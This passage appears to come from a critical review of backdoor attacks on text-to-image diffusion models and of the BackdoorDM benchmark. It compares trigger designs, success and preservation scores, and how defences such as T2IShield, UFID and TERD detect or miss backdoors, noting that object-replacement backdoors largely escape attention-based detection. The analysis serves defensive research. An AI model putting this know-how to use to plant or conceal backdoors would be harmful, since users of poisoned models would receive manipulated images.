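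The rows of the table are also hard to compare. A CLIP classifier trained for each target scored objects and styles, while BLIP scored whole captions and actions. The action test used captions about a person and an animal, written by ChatGPT. The 76% may mean that actions are harder to replace, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or that BLIP is worse at recognising them. Comparing the encoder combinations within one row avoids this problem, because the scoring model and captions stay the same.

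Their utility results also call for some caution. The clean Stable Diffusion 3 had an FID of 24.5, and the versions with adapters stayed close to that, from 24.3 to 25.0. They report that CLIP scores on clean captions barely changed from 15. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, their clean model scored 15.2, while the clean model in Chen and colleagues' SemBD experiments scored 26.4. Different captions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone explains it, FID is the better evidence that the attack left normal images intact.

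The same paper has a smaller test across models, with one object as the target:

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 99% | 98% |
| MELT | 100% | 100% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 46% |
| Personalisation | 92% | 6% |

SDXL has two text encoders and a larger U-Net. The attacks that change the encoders also worked on it, but EvilEdit and the personalisation attack mostly did not. This could reflect a real difference in how the attacks work, or those two may have needed new settings for SDXL. A single target is not enough to tell. The failures are still a good reason to doubt that VillanDiffusion's results for ten triggers would be the same on a newer model.

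### Triggers defined by meaning

SemBD, the attack triggered by a description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, provides a more direct test of caption similarity. Like VillanDiffusion, it does not change the text encoder.

Chen and colleagues first checked that the attack was not limited to one cat and one butterfly. Over five pairs of trigger and target, its average success rate was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Over six random seeds, the averages were 99.95% and 99.8%. When training used too few wordings of the trigger, the success rate was low or unstable.

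They then wrote different types of captions that contained part of the trigger's meaning, with 100 captions per type. They measured how often each type activated the backdoor and how similar it was to the full trigger captions.

| Caption type | Similarity, SD 1.5 | Activated, SD 1.5 | Similarity, SDXL | Activated, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | 0.66 | 7.0% | 0.91 | 37.8% |
| No chasing | 0.76 | 14.5% | 0.93 | 13.4% |
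| No butterfly | 0.72 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 0% |
| No yard | 0.73 | 17.8% | 0.92 | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0.72 | 0% | 0.89 | 2.0% |
| Three elements missing | 0.50 | 0% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 0.68 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.19 | 0% | 0.78 | 0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that lower similarity generally leads to fewer false activations. This is true at the extremes, where unrelated captions never activated the backdoor, but in the middle, similarity predicts activation poorly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, three types of caption had a similarity of 0.72 or 0.73 but activated the backdoor 0%, 3.0% and 17.8% of the time. On SDXL, captions without a cat activated the backdoor almost five times as often as captions about similar scenes, though both had a similarity of 0.91.

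All 100 new wordings of the full trigger activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with similarities to the training wordings between 0.65 and 0.94. Even the wording with a similarity of 0.65 worked, while most captions that left out the yard did not work at 0.73. The denoiser was responding to something the similarity score doesn't capture, such as which elements the caption included.

The same similarity score can also mean different things on different models. On SDXL, a completely unrelated caption had an average similarity of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.81 average for the full trigger captions on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A useful cut-off for caption similarity on one model would therefore not work on the other.

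SemBD's utility term, however, adds a penalty for incomplete captions, which teaches the model to distinguish them from the full trigger. VillanDiffusion's loss includes the original captions as clean examples, but not captions chosen for being close to the triggered ones. As on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the penalty reduced unwanted activations on SDXL, where incomplete captions activated the backdoor 81% of the time without it and 5.7% with it. How distinct a trigger must be therefore depends partly on the training.

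The exact rates are noisy. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the penalty's weight rose from 0.4 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the false activation rate was 2.1%, 3.0%, 7.3% and 1.2%. A stronger penalty should not make false activations more common, so most of this is probably variation between training runs. Differences of a few points between caption types may also be noise, but the gap between 0% and 17.8% is too large to dismiss as noise.

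### Short captions and long ones

The similarity between a clean and a triggered caption also depends on the rest of the caption. The trigger "beautiful cat" makes up most of "a photo of a beautiful cat" but only a small part of a description of a busy kitchen with a beautiful cat on the counter.

In *PEPPER*, Chew and colleagues compared attacks on short and long captions before testing their defence. They ran VillanDiffusion, RickRolling, Textual Inversion and EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion with nine triggers in all. The short captions were "a photo of" followed by the trigger. For the long ones, they used 100 captions from MS-COCO. Most attacks succeeded almost every time on short captions. On long captions, most success rates dropped considerably, and EvilEdit's fell to zero.

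In their original evaluations, Textual Inversion and EvilEdit reported results on short templates, while RickRolling and VillanDiffusion used captions from standard datasets. Comparing the published scores would therefore have favoured the attacks tested on easier captions.

One likely reason for the drop is that the text encoder's vector for a word depends on the rest of the caption. The vector for "cat" in a long caption differs from the one in a short caption, and EvilEdit adjusts the cross-attention weights to fit only the trigger phrase by itself. In a long caption, attention is also shared among more words. Either effect would weaken the trigger even if its wording stays the same.

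Length is probably not the only factor, because EvilEdit succeeded more than half the time on MS-COCO captions in the benchmark of Lin and colleagues. The two groups may have chosen different captions or inserted the trigger in different places. The short and long tests in *PEPPER* also differ in variety, since the short one repeats a single sentence and the long one has 100 different scenes. A researcher could isolate the effect of length by starting with "a photo of a beautiful cat" and adding one detail at a time, keeping the trigger in the same position.

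Chew and colleagues also found that phrases similar to a backdoor's trigger can activate it. An EvilEdit backdoor that turned "beautiful cat" into a zebra also produced a zebra for "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat). In another test, with the trigger "mb pen", they replaced words with synonyms, and the attack succeeded every time, even at the highest replacement rate. This result is less convincing because "mb" has no obvious synonym and may not have been replaced.

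As with SemBD, only near-miss captions would show how distinct the trigger must be. For the trigger "beautiful cat", an evaluator could try "cat", "beautiful dog" and "pretty cat", and report how often each produced the target. "Cat" is the most important of these to test, because people will type it often.

### Many triggers in one model

With more than one backdoor, each trigger has to be distinct from the other triggers as well as from ordinary captions. Fifty triggers form 1,225 pairs, and 500 form almost 125,000. If two triggers have very similar embeddings but different targets, the mixture argument applies again, and the model may generate either target for either trigger.

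Triggers could also leak into ordinary captions, as "anonymous" did on Pokémon. That might explain why, in *Awakening the Hydra*, most ordinary captions no longer produced a matching image once the attackers had poisoned 50 concepts with VillanDiffusion. But repeated training could also have damaged the model's general ability to follow captions. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to check whether the mismatched images showed one of the attackers' targets or just a poor picture of what the caption described.

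## Reading the benchmark results for text-to-image attacks

BackdoorDM includes six text-to-image attacks, in ten versions. For nine of them, Lin and colleagues planted the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5 using LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION selected for good-looking pictures, and generated test images from captions in the MS-COCO 2014 validation set. They ran the remaining version, VillanDiffusion's caption attack, on celebrity faces.

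All the object attacks had to replace a dog with a cat. The style attacks had to turn the image into a black-and-white photo, and the patch attacks had to put a small picture in one corner. The object scores therefore cover only one swap, which may be easier than most because dogs and cats appear in similar places and poses. In their BlackMirror experiments, Li and colleagues used both a cat and a clock as targets for PaaS, but BackdoorDM has no second target for comparison.

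The published success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with testing each attack on 1,000 images. If so, differences of a few percentage points between attacks could be due to chance.

### The questions behind the scores

GPT-4o writes and answers the questions in a single request for each image, so two attacks tested on the same caption can be scored on different questions. However, each image's ASR and PSR results come from the same request, so the limits on the joint score apply.

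For object replacement, PSR excludes the replaced object and everything in the caption that describes it, according to the instructions given to GPT-4o. With the caption "Three black dogs running on the beach", GPT-4o checks only for the beach, so an attack that produces one white cat asleep on a beach would still get a full preservation score.

For patch and style targets, the list still includes the dogs. The patch instructions use the same example caption, with questions about any dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. An image with no dog fails three of the four. A PSR of 85% for object replacement therefore measures something different from a PSR of 85% for a patch. Lin and colleagues warn that most of their scores are comparable only within one target type.

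### Replacing a dog with a cat

PaaS appears twice in the object results, once with Textual Inversion and once with DreamBooth. The joint score is the average share of other details kept, counting an image as zero if it has no cat. Lin and colleagues did not report this score, so the table gives the ranges that ASR and PSR allow.

| Attack | ASR | PSR | Possible joint score | Target CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
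| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.25% | 46.35% to 61.1% | 26.68 |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.19% | 22.49% to 40.3% | 24.90 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.22% | 11.52% to 51.3% | 21.72 |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 30.34% | 19.04% to 30.34% | 19.82 |
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 2.3% to 5.5% | 23.88 |

RickRolling is the best attack by ASR and the worst by PSR. Lin and colleagues correctly conclude that no method does well on every measure, but the joint score allows a more definite ranking. EvilEdit's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible scores of BadT2I, Textual Inversion and RickRolling, so it must have beaten all three at drawing a cat while keeping the rest of the scene.

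Only DreamBooth could have matched EvilEdit's joint score, and only with an unlikely combination of results. DreamBooth would have to keep at least 90% of the details in images with a cat and at most 28% in images without one. EvilEdit would also have to score no more than 51.3%, which means keeping at least 87% of the details in the images where it failed to draw a cat. If success and preservation were unrelated in both attacks, the joint scores would be about 52% for EvilEdit and 31% for DreamBooth.

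EvilEdit's lead over BadT2I is the narrowest of the guaranteed leads, at about six points in the worst case. Some of EvilEdit's successes may show a cat next to the dog, because the ASR question doesn't cover whether the dog is gone. If more than about 6% of all its images did, EvilEdit would no longer be certain to beat BadT2I under a stricter definition of replacement. It would probably still do so, since the order would change only if BadT2I's score were at its maximum.

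RickRolling has a low PSR because its target in Lin and colleagues' settings is the whole caption "A photo of a cat". It is the strongest of the five attacks for an attacker who wants a cat in any setting, but EvilEdit is the better choice for changing the animal while keeping the user's scene.

EvilEdit also ranks first on target CLIP score, but an attack can score well on this metric while changing little in the image. BadT2I scores five points higher than Textual Inversion, although it produces a cat less than half as often. Its images keep most of the scene, and a dog on a bench already matches much of the caption "a cat on a bench". Without the unmodified model's score on the same captions, a reader cannot tell how much of BadT2I's 24.90 comes from the backdoor.

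### The classifier and GPT-4o

Lin and colleagues also scored the object attacks with the ViT classifier. The last column below shows the difference between the two success rates divided by GPT-4o's rate.

| Attack | PSR | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, ViT | Shortfall with ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 85.25% | 61.1% | 37.1% | 39% |
| BadT2I | 82.19% | 40.3% | 24.8% | 38% |
| DreamBooth | 60.22% | 51.3% | 43.3% | 16% |
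| Textual Inversion | 30.34% | 88.7% | 76.3% | 14% |
| RickRolling | 5.5% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 1% |

RickRolling ranks first, Textual Inversion second and BadT2I last under both ViT and GPT-4o scoring. In between, DreamBooth ranks above EvilEdit with ViT and below it with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues say the two sets of scores follow similar trends and suggest that GPT-4o's are higher because its evaluation covers more of the image.

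The shortfall grows with PSR, which supports that explanation. The classifier gives one label per image, and the more of the scene an attack keeps, the more likely that label is to name something other than the cat. It therefore lowers the scores of attacks that preserve the scene, as object-replacement attacks are supposed to do. The pattern could also mean that in crowded pictures GPT-4o reports more cats that aren't there. Running both judges on the unmodified model's images would show how often GPT-4o makes this error.

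The choice of judge also affects the joint scores. With ViT's success rate, EvilEdit's range is 22.35% to 37.1%, which overlaps with the ranges for BadT2I, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, so only its lead over RickRolling remains certain. Ranking EvilEdit above the other three therefore depends on GPT-4o's answers, though these are probably better evidence for scenes with several objects.

### Normal images after the attack

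The GPT-4o and ViT scores differ more for images without the trigger. GPT-4o's ACC is the share of caption details that appear in the image, and ViT's ACC is the share of images it classifies as a dog.

| Attack | ACC, GPT-4o | ACC, ViT | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 84.27% | 51.7% | 18.44 | 0.0055 |
| BadT2I | 83.94% | 54.0% | 17.95 | 0.2133 |
| RickRolling | 83.41% | 52.4% | 19.25 | 0.1745 |
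| EvilEdit | 83.01% | 49.2% | 17.67 | 0.1783 |
| DreamBooth | 70.87% | 48.5% | 38.25 | 0.5877 |

These results have no row for the unmodified model, but Textual Inversion can stand in for it. Its LPIPS of 0.0055 means its images are almost identical to the unmodified model's, as expected of a method that only adds a new word.

Compared with that baseline, RickRolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit lost at most 1.3 points of ACC, and their FID changed by less than one point. Their LPIPS scores show that their images differ from the unmodified model's, but the images seem about as good. DreamBooth lost more than 13 points of ACC, and its FID doubled.

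ViT, which checks only for a dog, barely registers this damage. It gives DreamBooth 48.5% and EvilEdit 49.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. DreamBooth's model does much worse than EvilEdit's on both FID and GPT-4o's ACC.

### Patches and styles

BadT2I did much better with patches and styles than with objects. The table gives the results for both kinds of target.

| Target | Attack | ASR | PSR | Possible joint score | ACC | FID |
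|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadT2I | 99.6% | 89.69% | 89.29% to 89.69% | 84.51% | 21.34 |
| Patch | BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 25.72% | 0% to 25.72% | 19.48% | 105.20 |
| Style | BadT2I | 91.3% | 90.68% | 81.98% to 90.68% | 84.82% | 19.00 |
| Style | RickRolling | 96.3% | 65.92% | 62.22% to 65.92% | 86.18% | 19.05 |

For patches, BadT2I does better on every measure. For styles, RickRolling's success rate is five points higher, but BadT2I must have the better joint score because its minimum possible score is 16 points above RickRolling's maximum. The models' normal images are about equally good, with FIDs of 19.00 and 19.05.

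Lin and colleagues suggest that RickRolling's PSR is lower because its trigger changes letters in the caption, which affects the text used for the evaluation. If GPT-4o misreads a word with a foreign letter, it could generate the wrong question despite instructions to ignore the trigger.

The attack's design is another possible explanation. Struppek and colleagues trained the encoder to treat the word containing the trigger as the attribute. With the Cyrillic letter in "dog", the encoder would learn to replace the dog with the style, so the dog really could disappear. To test this, an evaluator could put the letter only in an unimportant word such as "photo". If PSR then rose to around 90%, the loss of content would depend on where the trigger goes. Rescoring the existing images with the original captions would test whether GPT-4o had misread the altered ones.

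### Targets that fit the caption

Lin and colleagues infer from BadT2I's results that its method suits targets that don't conflict with the caption. A black-and-white photo or a picture with a logo in the corner can still show everything the user asked for, but a cat in place of a dog contradicts the caption. After comparing the style and object results more generally, they say that a non-conflicting target "may be an easier task to attack".

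This is plausible, because the U-Net in BadT2I still receives an embedding that describes a dog, and the backdoor has to override it. But the object version also trained for only 3.9 hours, compared with 7.0 for the patch and 8.4 for the style. If each step took a similar time, it had roughly half as many training steps as the others. Zhai and colleagues had found that objects need about four times as many steps as patches. The object model also had the lowest FID and LPIPS of the three, which is consistent with less training. Some of the gap between 40.3% and 99.6% could therefore come from stopping the object version's training early.

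The original BadT2I experiments don't show the same advantage for styles. Zhai and colleagues reported success rates of 60.1% for turning images into watercolours and 65.8% for replacing dogs with cats, so the attack did slightly better when its target conflicted with the caption. These experiments used a different style and different judges, and removing colour may be easier than imitating watercolour. RickRolling also succeeded about equally often at drawing a cat and at making a black-and-white photo, but it replaced the whole caption to draw the cat.

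A fairer test would train one BadT2I model to replace the dog with a zebra and another to keep the dog and add a zebra, using the same number of training steps. This would separate the effect of conflict from the effects of the other differences. Lin and colleagues already have much of what the test requires. For their unscored ObjectAdd examples, they adapted BadT2I's training method to turn "dog" into "dog and a zebra", and EvilEdit's to turn "dog" into "three dogs".

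### Changing fewer weights

Lin and colleagues say that Textual Inversion does much better than DreamBooth on specificity and utility, and conclude that an attacker should change fewer of the model's weights.

This comparison's conclusion about utility is sound but unsurprising, since adding a word doesn't change the model's other behaviour. Its conclusion about specificity depends on the measure. Textual Inversion draws a cat more often (88.7% vs. 51.3%), but DreamBooth keeps twice as much of the rest of the caption and has a higher target CLIP score. The ranges of their possible joint scores overlap, so the published results don't show which is better at both replacing the dog and keeping the scene.

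According to Lin and colleagues, both methods used a learning rate of 0.0005, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that works for a single word vector may be much too high for a large network, which could explain why DreamBooth damaged normal images. A lower rate might have produced a better DreamBooth backdoor with less damage.

Li and colleagues also used mainly the Textual Inversion version of PaaS for BlackMirror, following the original PaaS paper, because it was the stronger attack. This is some evidence that its higher success rate is not peculiar to the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the number of altered weights causes the difference.

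The other attacks in the table give little support to a general rule. BadT2I retrains the U-Net, yet its FID is 17.95, against 18.44 for Textual Inversion. RickRolling changes the text encoder and reaches the target more often than either version of PaaS. Comparing two personalisation methods is not enough to test the rule, because their training objectives differ and they share a learning rate. A proper test could vary how many weights a single method can change, for instance with LoRA adapters of increasing rank, and tune the learning rate for each.

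### Weak poisoning or a broken model

BiBadDiff changes only the training data, stamping a patch on some pictures and giving them the wrong captions. Its patch appeared in 34.1% of triggered images, compared with 99.6% for BadT2I. Lin and colleagues conclude that poisoning a small part of the data, as in classic attacks on classifiers, is less effective on diffusion models in practice. They note that BiBadDiff's original tests used simple captions such as "A photo of a [class name]", while theirs used more complex descriptions.

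The scores without the trigger suggest a more basic problem, which is that the BiBadDiff model had largely stopped following captions. Its normal images showed only 19.48% of caption details (ACC), and its FID was 105. Even the damaged DreamBooth model kept 70.87% of the details and had an FID of 38. BiBadDiff's PSR was slightly higher than its ACC, at 25.72%, so the trigger did not cause the damage to the images.

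A model in that state is a poor test of whether a poisoned dataset can install a backdoor. The training run may have used unsuitable settings, or training on a narrow set of pictures may have erased most of what the model had learned before. The missing control is a model trained in the same way on the same pictures, without the patches and with correct captions. If its ACC were also around 20%, the training procedure, not the poisoning, would have caused most or all of the damage.

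The LoRA experiment by Lyu and colleagues provides better evidence on plain poisoning. An ordinary adapter trained on the poisoned data reached the target only 5.4% of the time. The full method worked almost every time with the same data and base model, so neither the data nor the base model explains the adapter's failure. The result supports a similar conclusion, though only for adapters and one trigger.

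### Faces beside CIFAR-10

The benchmark's table of fixed-picture attacks includes VillanDiffusion's caption attack, which uses the phrase "latte coffee" as the trigger and a cat picture as the target. The other four attacks there use noise triggers on unconditional models.

| Attack | Training images | MSE | FID | Runtime | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, caption trigger | CelebA-HQ-Dialog faces | 0.0010 | 28.81 | 29.4 hours | 100% |
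| VillanDiffusion, noise trigger | CIFAR-10 | 0.0300 | 13.50 | 1.1 hours | 10% |
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 0.0200 | 18.21 | 1.1 hours | 10% |
| TrojDiff | CIFAR-10 | 0.0700 | 19.71 | 23.1 hours | 10% |
| InviBackdoor | CIFAR-10 | 0.0950 | 58.19 | 9.1 hours | 10% |

Lin and colleagues say that the caption attack has the best specificity in the table but sacrifices a lot of utility, because its FID is high. The high FID doesn't show a loss of utility, because the scores come from different datasets. The caption attack's FID compares generated faces with real faces, while the others compare small generated images of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10. Even two clean models would get different scores on these datasets. Lin and colleagues exempt FID and LPIPS from their warning about comparing target types, which may encourage readers to rank the scores despite the difference in datasets.

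The table doesn't give the change in FID from a clean model on the same faces, which is the figure that matters. In the original VillanDiffusion experiments on this dataset, most backdoored models had a slightly better FID than the clean one, which scored 24.5. The gap of about four points between that score and 28.81 isn't a reliable measure of the loss, because two groups had already obtained FIDs four points apart for the same clean Stable Diffusion model.

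The claim about specificity also depends on how much data each attack poisoned. The caption attack trained on a triggered copy of every example, while the noise attacks modified only 10% of examples. When Lin and colleagues raised that share to 30%, the MSE of VillanDiffusion's noise attack fell from 0.03 to 0.0000155, and its FID improved slightly, to 13.18. The caption attack, with an MSE of 0.001, then no longer ranked first.

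The re-run shows that "latte coffee" can work very reliably on faces. The mean MSE in the benchmark was 0.001, so hardly any images can have missed the target. If each miss had an error of 0.1, one miss per hundred images would account for the whole figure. Chou and colleagues had reported a success rate of only 63.5% for this trigger with a cat target. The two experiments probably differed in training or in the target picture, so the trigger phrase alone can't explain the earlier failures.

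### Captions, pictures and percentages

The benchmark's "data usage" column doesn't count the same thing for every attack. It gives a share of the training set for the fixed-picture attacks and a number of examples for the others. Even among the object attacks, the examples vary in kind:

| Attack on objects | Runtime | Data usage | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 17 seconds | 0 | No training data |
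| RickRolling | 4.8 minutes | 25,600 | Captions |
| Textual Inversion | 39 minutes | 6 | Pictures |
| DreamBooth | 44 minutes | 6 | Pictures |
| BadT2I | 3.9 hours | 500 | Pictures with captions |

Ranking the attacks by this column would mostly penalise RickRolling for using text. RickRolling used 25,600 captions and PaaS used six photographs, a ratio of over 4,000 to one. But an attacker can download that many captions in moments, and may have more trouble finding six suitable photographs of an unusual target. The style version of RickRolling used 51,200 captions and still took only nine minutes.

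EvilEdit's result is easier to interpret. It needs no data and ran about 17 times as fast as RickRolling, the next fastest method, and more than 800 times as fast as BadT2I. Most reasonable changes to the training settings would not eliminate gaps that large, but they might eliminate the difference between 39 and 44 minutes for the two PaaS methods.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated eight of the tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each cell gives the score on version 1.5, then on version 2.0.

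| Target | Attack | ASR | PSR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadT2I | 99.6% / 67.7% | 89.69% / 67.09% | 84.51% / 90.85% |
| Object | RickRolling | 96.8% / 83.7% | 5.5% / 8.53% | 83.41% / 85.19% |
| Object | BadT2I | 40.3% / 8.3% | 82.19% / 91.96% | 83.94% / 85.42% |
| Object | Textual Inversion | 88.7% / 67.7% | 30.34% / 67.09% | 84.27% / 85.77% |
| Object | DreamBooth | 51.3% / 4.4% | 60.22% / 63.93% | 70.87% / 71.27% |
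| Object | EvilEdit | 61.1% / 52.6% | 85.25% / 76.6% | 83.01% / 76.6% |
| Style | RickRolling | 96.3% / 95.5% | 65.92% / 62.89% | 86.18% / 86.94% |
| Style | BadT2I | 91.3% / 89.8% | 90.68% / 91.3% | 84.82% / 88.11% |

Some of these figures look like copying errors. BadT2I's patch backdoor and Textual Inversion both have an ASR of 67.7% and a PSR of 67.09% on version 2.0, although they are different attacks with different targets. At least one pair is probably wrong. EvilEdit's PSR and ACC are both 76.6%, and it is the only attack whose ACC fell on the newer model. The fall may be real, or someone may have entered the PSR as the ACC by mistake.

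If all the figures are correct, EvilEdit is no longer certain to beat Textual Inversion. On version 2.0, EvilEdit's joint score is between 29.2% and 52.6%, and Textual Inversion's is between 34.79% and 67.09%. EvilEdit still beats the other three object attacks. Textual Inversion's scores are among the suspicious ones, so a reader would need to check the evaluation logs before concluding that the order has changed.

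PSR can rise when an attack stops working. For example, when BadT2I's object backdoor was tested on version 2.0, 8.3% of images contained a cat, and 91.96% of the other details were preserved.

ASR fell in all eight tests, and Lin and colleagues conclude that version 2.0 is generally harder to attack. They suggest that more diverse training data made it more capable and robust, but they didn't test this. The drops varied widely, from almost 47 points for DreamBooth and 32 for BadT2I's object version to less than two points for each of the two style attacks, where the change could be due to chance. If version 2.0 resisted backdoors in general, the style attacks should have become less reliable too.

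DreamBooth's normal images also make it hard to argue that version 2.0 is more robust than version 1.5. DreamBooth's ACC was about 14 points below Textual Inversion's on version 2.0 and 13 points below on version 1.5. Its training therefore damaged the newer model about as much as the older one, even though it failed to install a working backdoor there.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 also has a different text encoder, from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The new encoder may represent a trigger less distinctly than the old one did, which would weaken attacks that leave the encoder unchanged. That might explain some of the losses, but probably not the collapse of BadT2I's object version. If BadT2I's style version used the same trigger, the new encoder must have kept it distinct enough for the U-Net to respond nearly 90% of the time.

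Settings chosen for version 1.5 may also be unsuitable for version 2.0. Longer training runs with several learning rates would test this. If BadT2I's object backdoor recovered in those runs, its low score would be due more to the settings than to the model. Testing the encoder explanation requires separately measuring the caption similarity of each trigger under both encoders, which takes minutes and needs no backdoored model.

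Newer experiments use other models. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3.5, with prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion. It covers BadT2I, EvilEdit and RickRolling, but it measures how accurately a defence detects triggered prompts, so its results can't extend BackdoorDM's table of attack scores to those models. The DiffusionDB prompts would still be useful for extending the table, because users often write lists of styles and subjects, which are very different from MS-COCO captions.

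## Measuring defences on the same attacks

BackdoorDM also includes four defences, which Lin and colleagues ran against the attacks in the benchmark. Some detect backdoors and others try to stop them from working, so the two kinds need different scores.

A detector labels an input, or a whole model, as backdoored or clean. Its true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean cases it flags. Both rates are needed, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Papers often report accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, or AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

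Most test sets contain about as many triggered inputs as clean ones, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be if triggers were rare. On average, BlackMirror flags 95% of triggered captions and 15% of the others. If one caption in 1,000 contained a trigger, it would flag about 151 of the 1,000, and about 150 of those would be false alarms.

After a repair, the evaluator runs the attack again and records the change in attack success and in the quality of normal images. A repair should lower ASR and leave FID and ACC unchanged. The evaluator can score a detector similarly if the system refuses every caption the detector flags. If the detector catches a share r of successful attacks, the remaining success rate is ASR · (1 − r), and the harm to normal use is the share of normal captions refused.

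### How the four defences work

Elijah and TERD deal with noise triggers. Both try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, a technique called trigger inversion. It is possible because the attacker's noising process adds a little of the trigger at every step. Truong and Le describe one step as

x*ₜ = a(t) · x*ₜ₋₁ + b(t) · δ + √c(t) · ε

where x* is the noisy target picture, δ the trigger and ε random noise. The schedules a(t), b(t) and c(t) set the amount of each, and a clean process has b(t) = 0. A backdoored denoiser has learned to undo these steps, so triggered noise shifts its output by a multiple of δ.

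Elijah searches for a pattern that causes such a shift at the first denoising step. It adds the pattern to several noise samples and generates images. If the images have little internal variation and look much like one another, Elijah labels the model as backdoored. It then retrains the model to remove the shift.

TERD compares how the model denoises two different noise samples that contain the same candidate trigger, and adjusts the candidate to fit. It then generates the picture this candidate produces, assumes it is the attacker's target, and uses it to refine the trigger. TERD decides whether the model is backdoored by examining the reconstructed trigger instead of the generated images.

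T2IShield deals with caption triggers. It uses the cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word has the most weight. The maps normally differ from word to word, but some triggers make them all look alike, an effect called assimilation. One version of the detector computes

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map for word i, M̄ is the average map and L is the number of words. A low F is suspicious. Another version uses the covariance between maps. To repair the model, T2IShield masks parts of the caption to find the trigger, then edits the weights to remove its effect.

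Textual perturbation alters every caption before it reaches the model, using synonyms, translation and changes to individual characters. It doesn't change the model or try to identify suspicious captions.

### Detection and repair in the benchmark

Lin and colleagues tested TERD on three of the benchmark's four noise-triggered attacks, and it detected each at a rate of 100%.

Harder triggers might also lower that score. Truong and Le found that Elijah and TERD both work well on default triggers such as a white square, but much less well when the trigger is complex or the attacker poisoned little of the training data. Their method, PureDiffusion, uses the shift at many denoising steps instead of only the first, and they report near-perfect detection even for difficult triggers. Some of its reconstructed triggers produced the target more reliably than the originals. Evaluators should therefore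 test reconstructed triggers on the model, because a trigger that looks wrong may still work.

The repairs in the benchmark had limited success, and some damaged image quality. Textual perturbation raised the FID of VillanDiffusion's caption attack by 110, which implies an increase from 28.81 to about 139. Since the weights didn't change, the damage must have come from the altered captions. Chew and colleagues saw the same problem with an EvilEdit backdoor, where character edits could turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan". With textual perturbation, the FID was 85, and 32% of triggered images still showed the target according to GPT-4o.

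The results for T2IShield look like an error. The change listed for each score, including clean accuracy, is the undefended score with a minus sign, which would put every defended score at zero. Taken literally, this means the repaired model never draws the attacker's target or anything the user asked for. Perhaps the evaluation scored refused captions as zero, or someone subtracted the old scores from empty cells. These figures are not evidence that T2IShield removes backdoors.

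T2IShield's repair can also fail where its detector works. In tests by Li and colleagues, the detector caught 89% of VillanDiffusion's triggered captions. But when Chew and colleagues applied the full defence to VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger, 95% of triggered images still showed the target. The two groups used different captions, but a defence could plausibly detect a triggered caption and then edit the wrong word.

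### Detectability depends on the target

BackdoorDM has two tools for looking inside a backdoored model. One displays the cross-attention maps for each word, and the other compares neuron activations with and without the trigger. In the maps, Lin and colleagues found assimilation when the target was a fixed picture, but not when EvilEdit replaced one object with another.

The likely reason is that the other words in the caption don't affect a fixed picture. If the model draws the same cat whatever the caption says, "bench" doesn't control any region of the image. When EvilEdit replaces a dog with a cat, the model still has to draw a bench under it, so the map for "bench" should look normal.

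UFID, which flags captions whose images stay too similar when the wording changes, has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues measured this similarity for six backdoors:

| Attack | Target | Clean captions | Triggered captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed picture | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
| RickRolling | Whole caption replaced | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| BadT2I | Patch | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
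| BadT2I | Style | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |
| BadT2I | Object replaced | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| RickRolling | Style | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |

VillanDiffusion and BadT2I differ in method as well as target, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the target. The two RickRolling rows are better evidence because they share the same attack, trigger and clean baseline. Replacing the whole caption raised similarity by 0.132 and changing the style raised it by 0.007.

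Li and colleagues, like BackdoorDM, classify the whole-caption version of RickRolling as object replacement, but UFID responds to it as it would to an attack that produces a fixed picture. A defence paper that used this version of RickRolling as its only object-replacement attack would greatly overstate how well UFID handles object replacement.

The clean scores also differ between models. The VillanDiffusion and BadT2I baselines are 0.068 apart, eight times the shift caused by BadT2I's object backdoor, so a threshold set on one model may not work on another. With BadT2I's style backdoor, UFID flagged 88% of triggered captions but also 60% of clean ones.

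### What testing one attack would hide

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares four detectors, including its own TNC-Detect, on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives their accuracy, using the covariance version of T2IShield. NaviT2I measures how much each word changes neuron activations at the first denoising step.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, sentence trigger | DreamBooth | EvilEdit |
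|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 72.4% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 49.1% |
| UFID | 91.9% | 50.9% | 58.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| NaviT2I | 93.9% | 91.4% | 74.5% | 52.7% | 63.4% |
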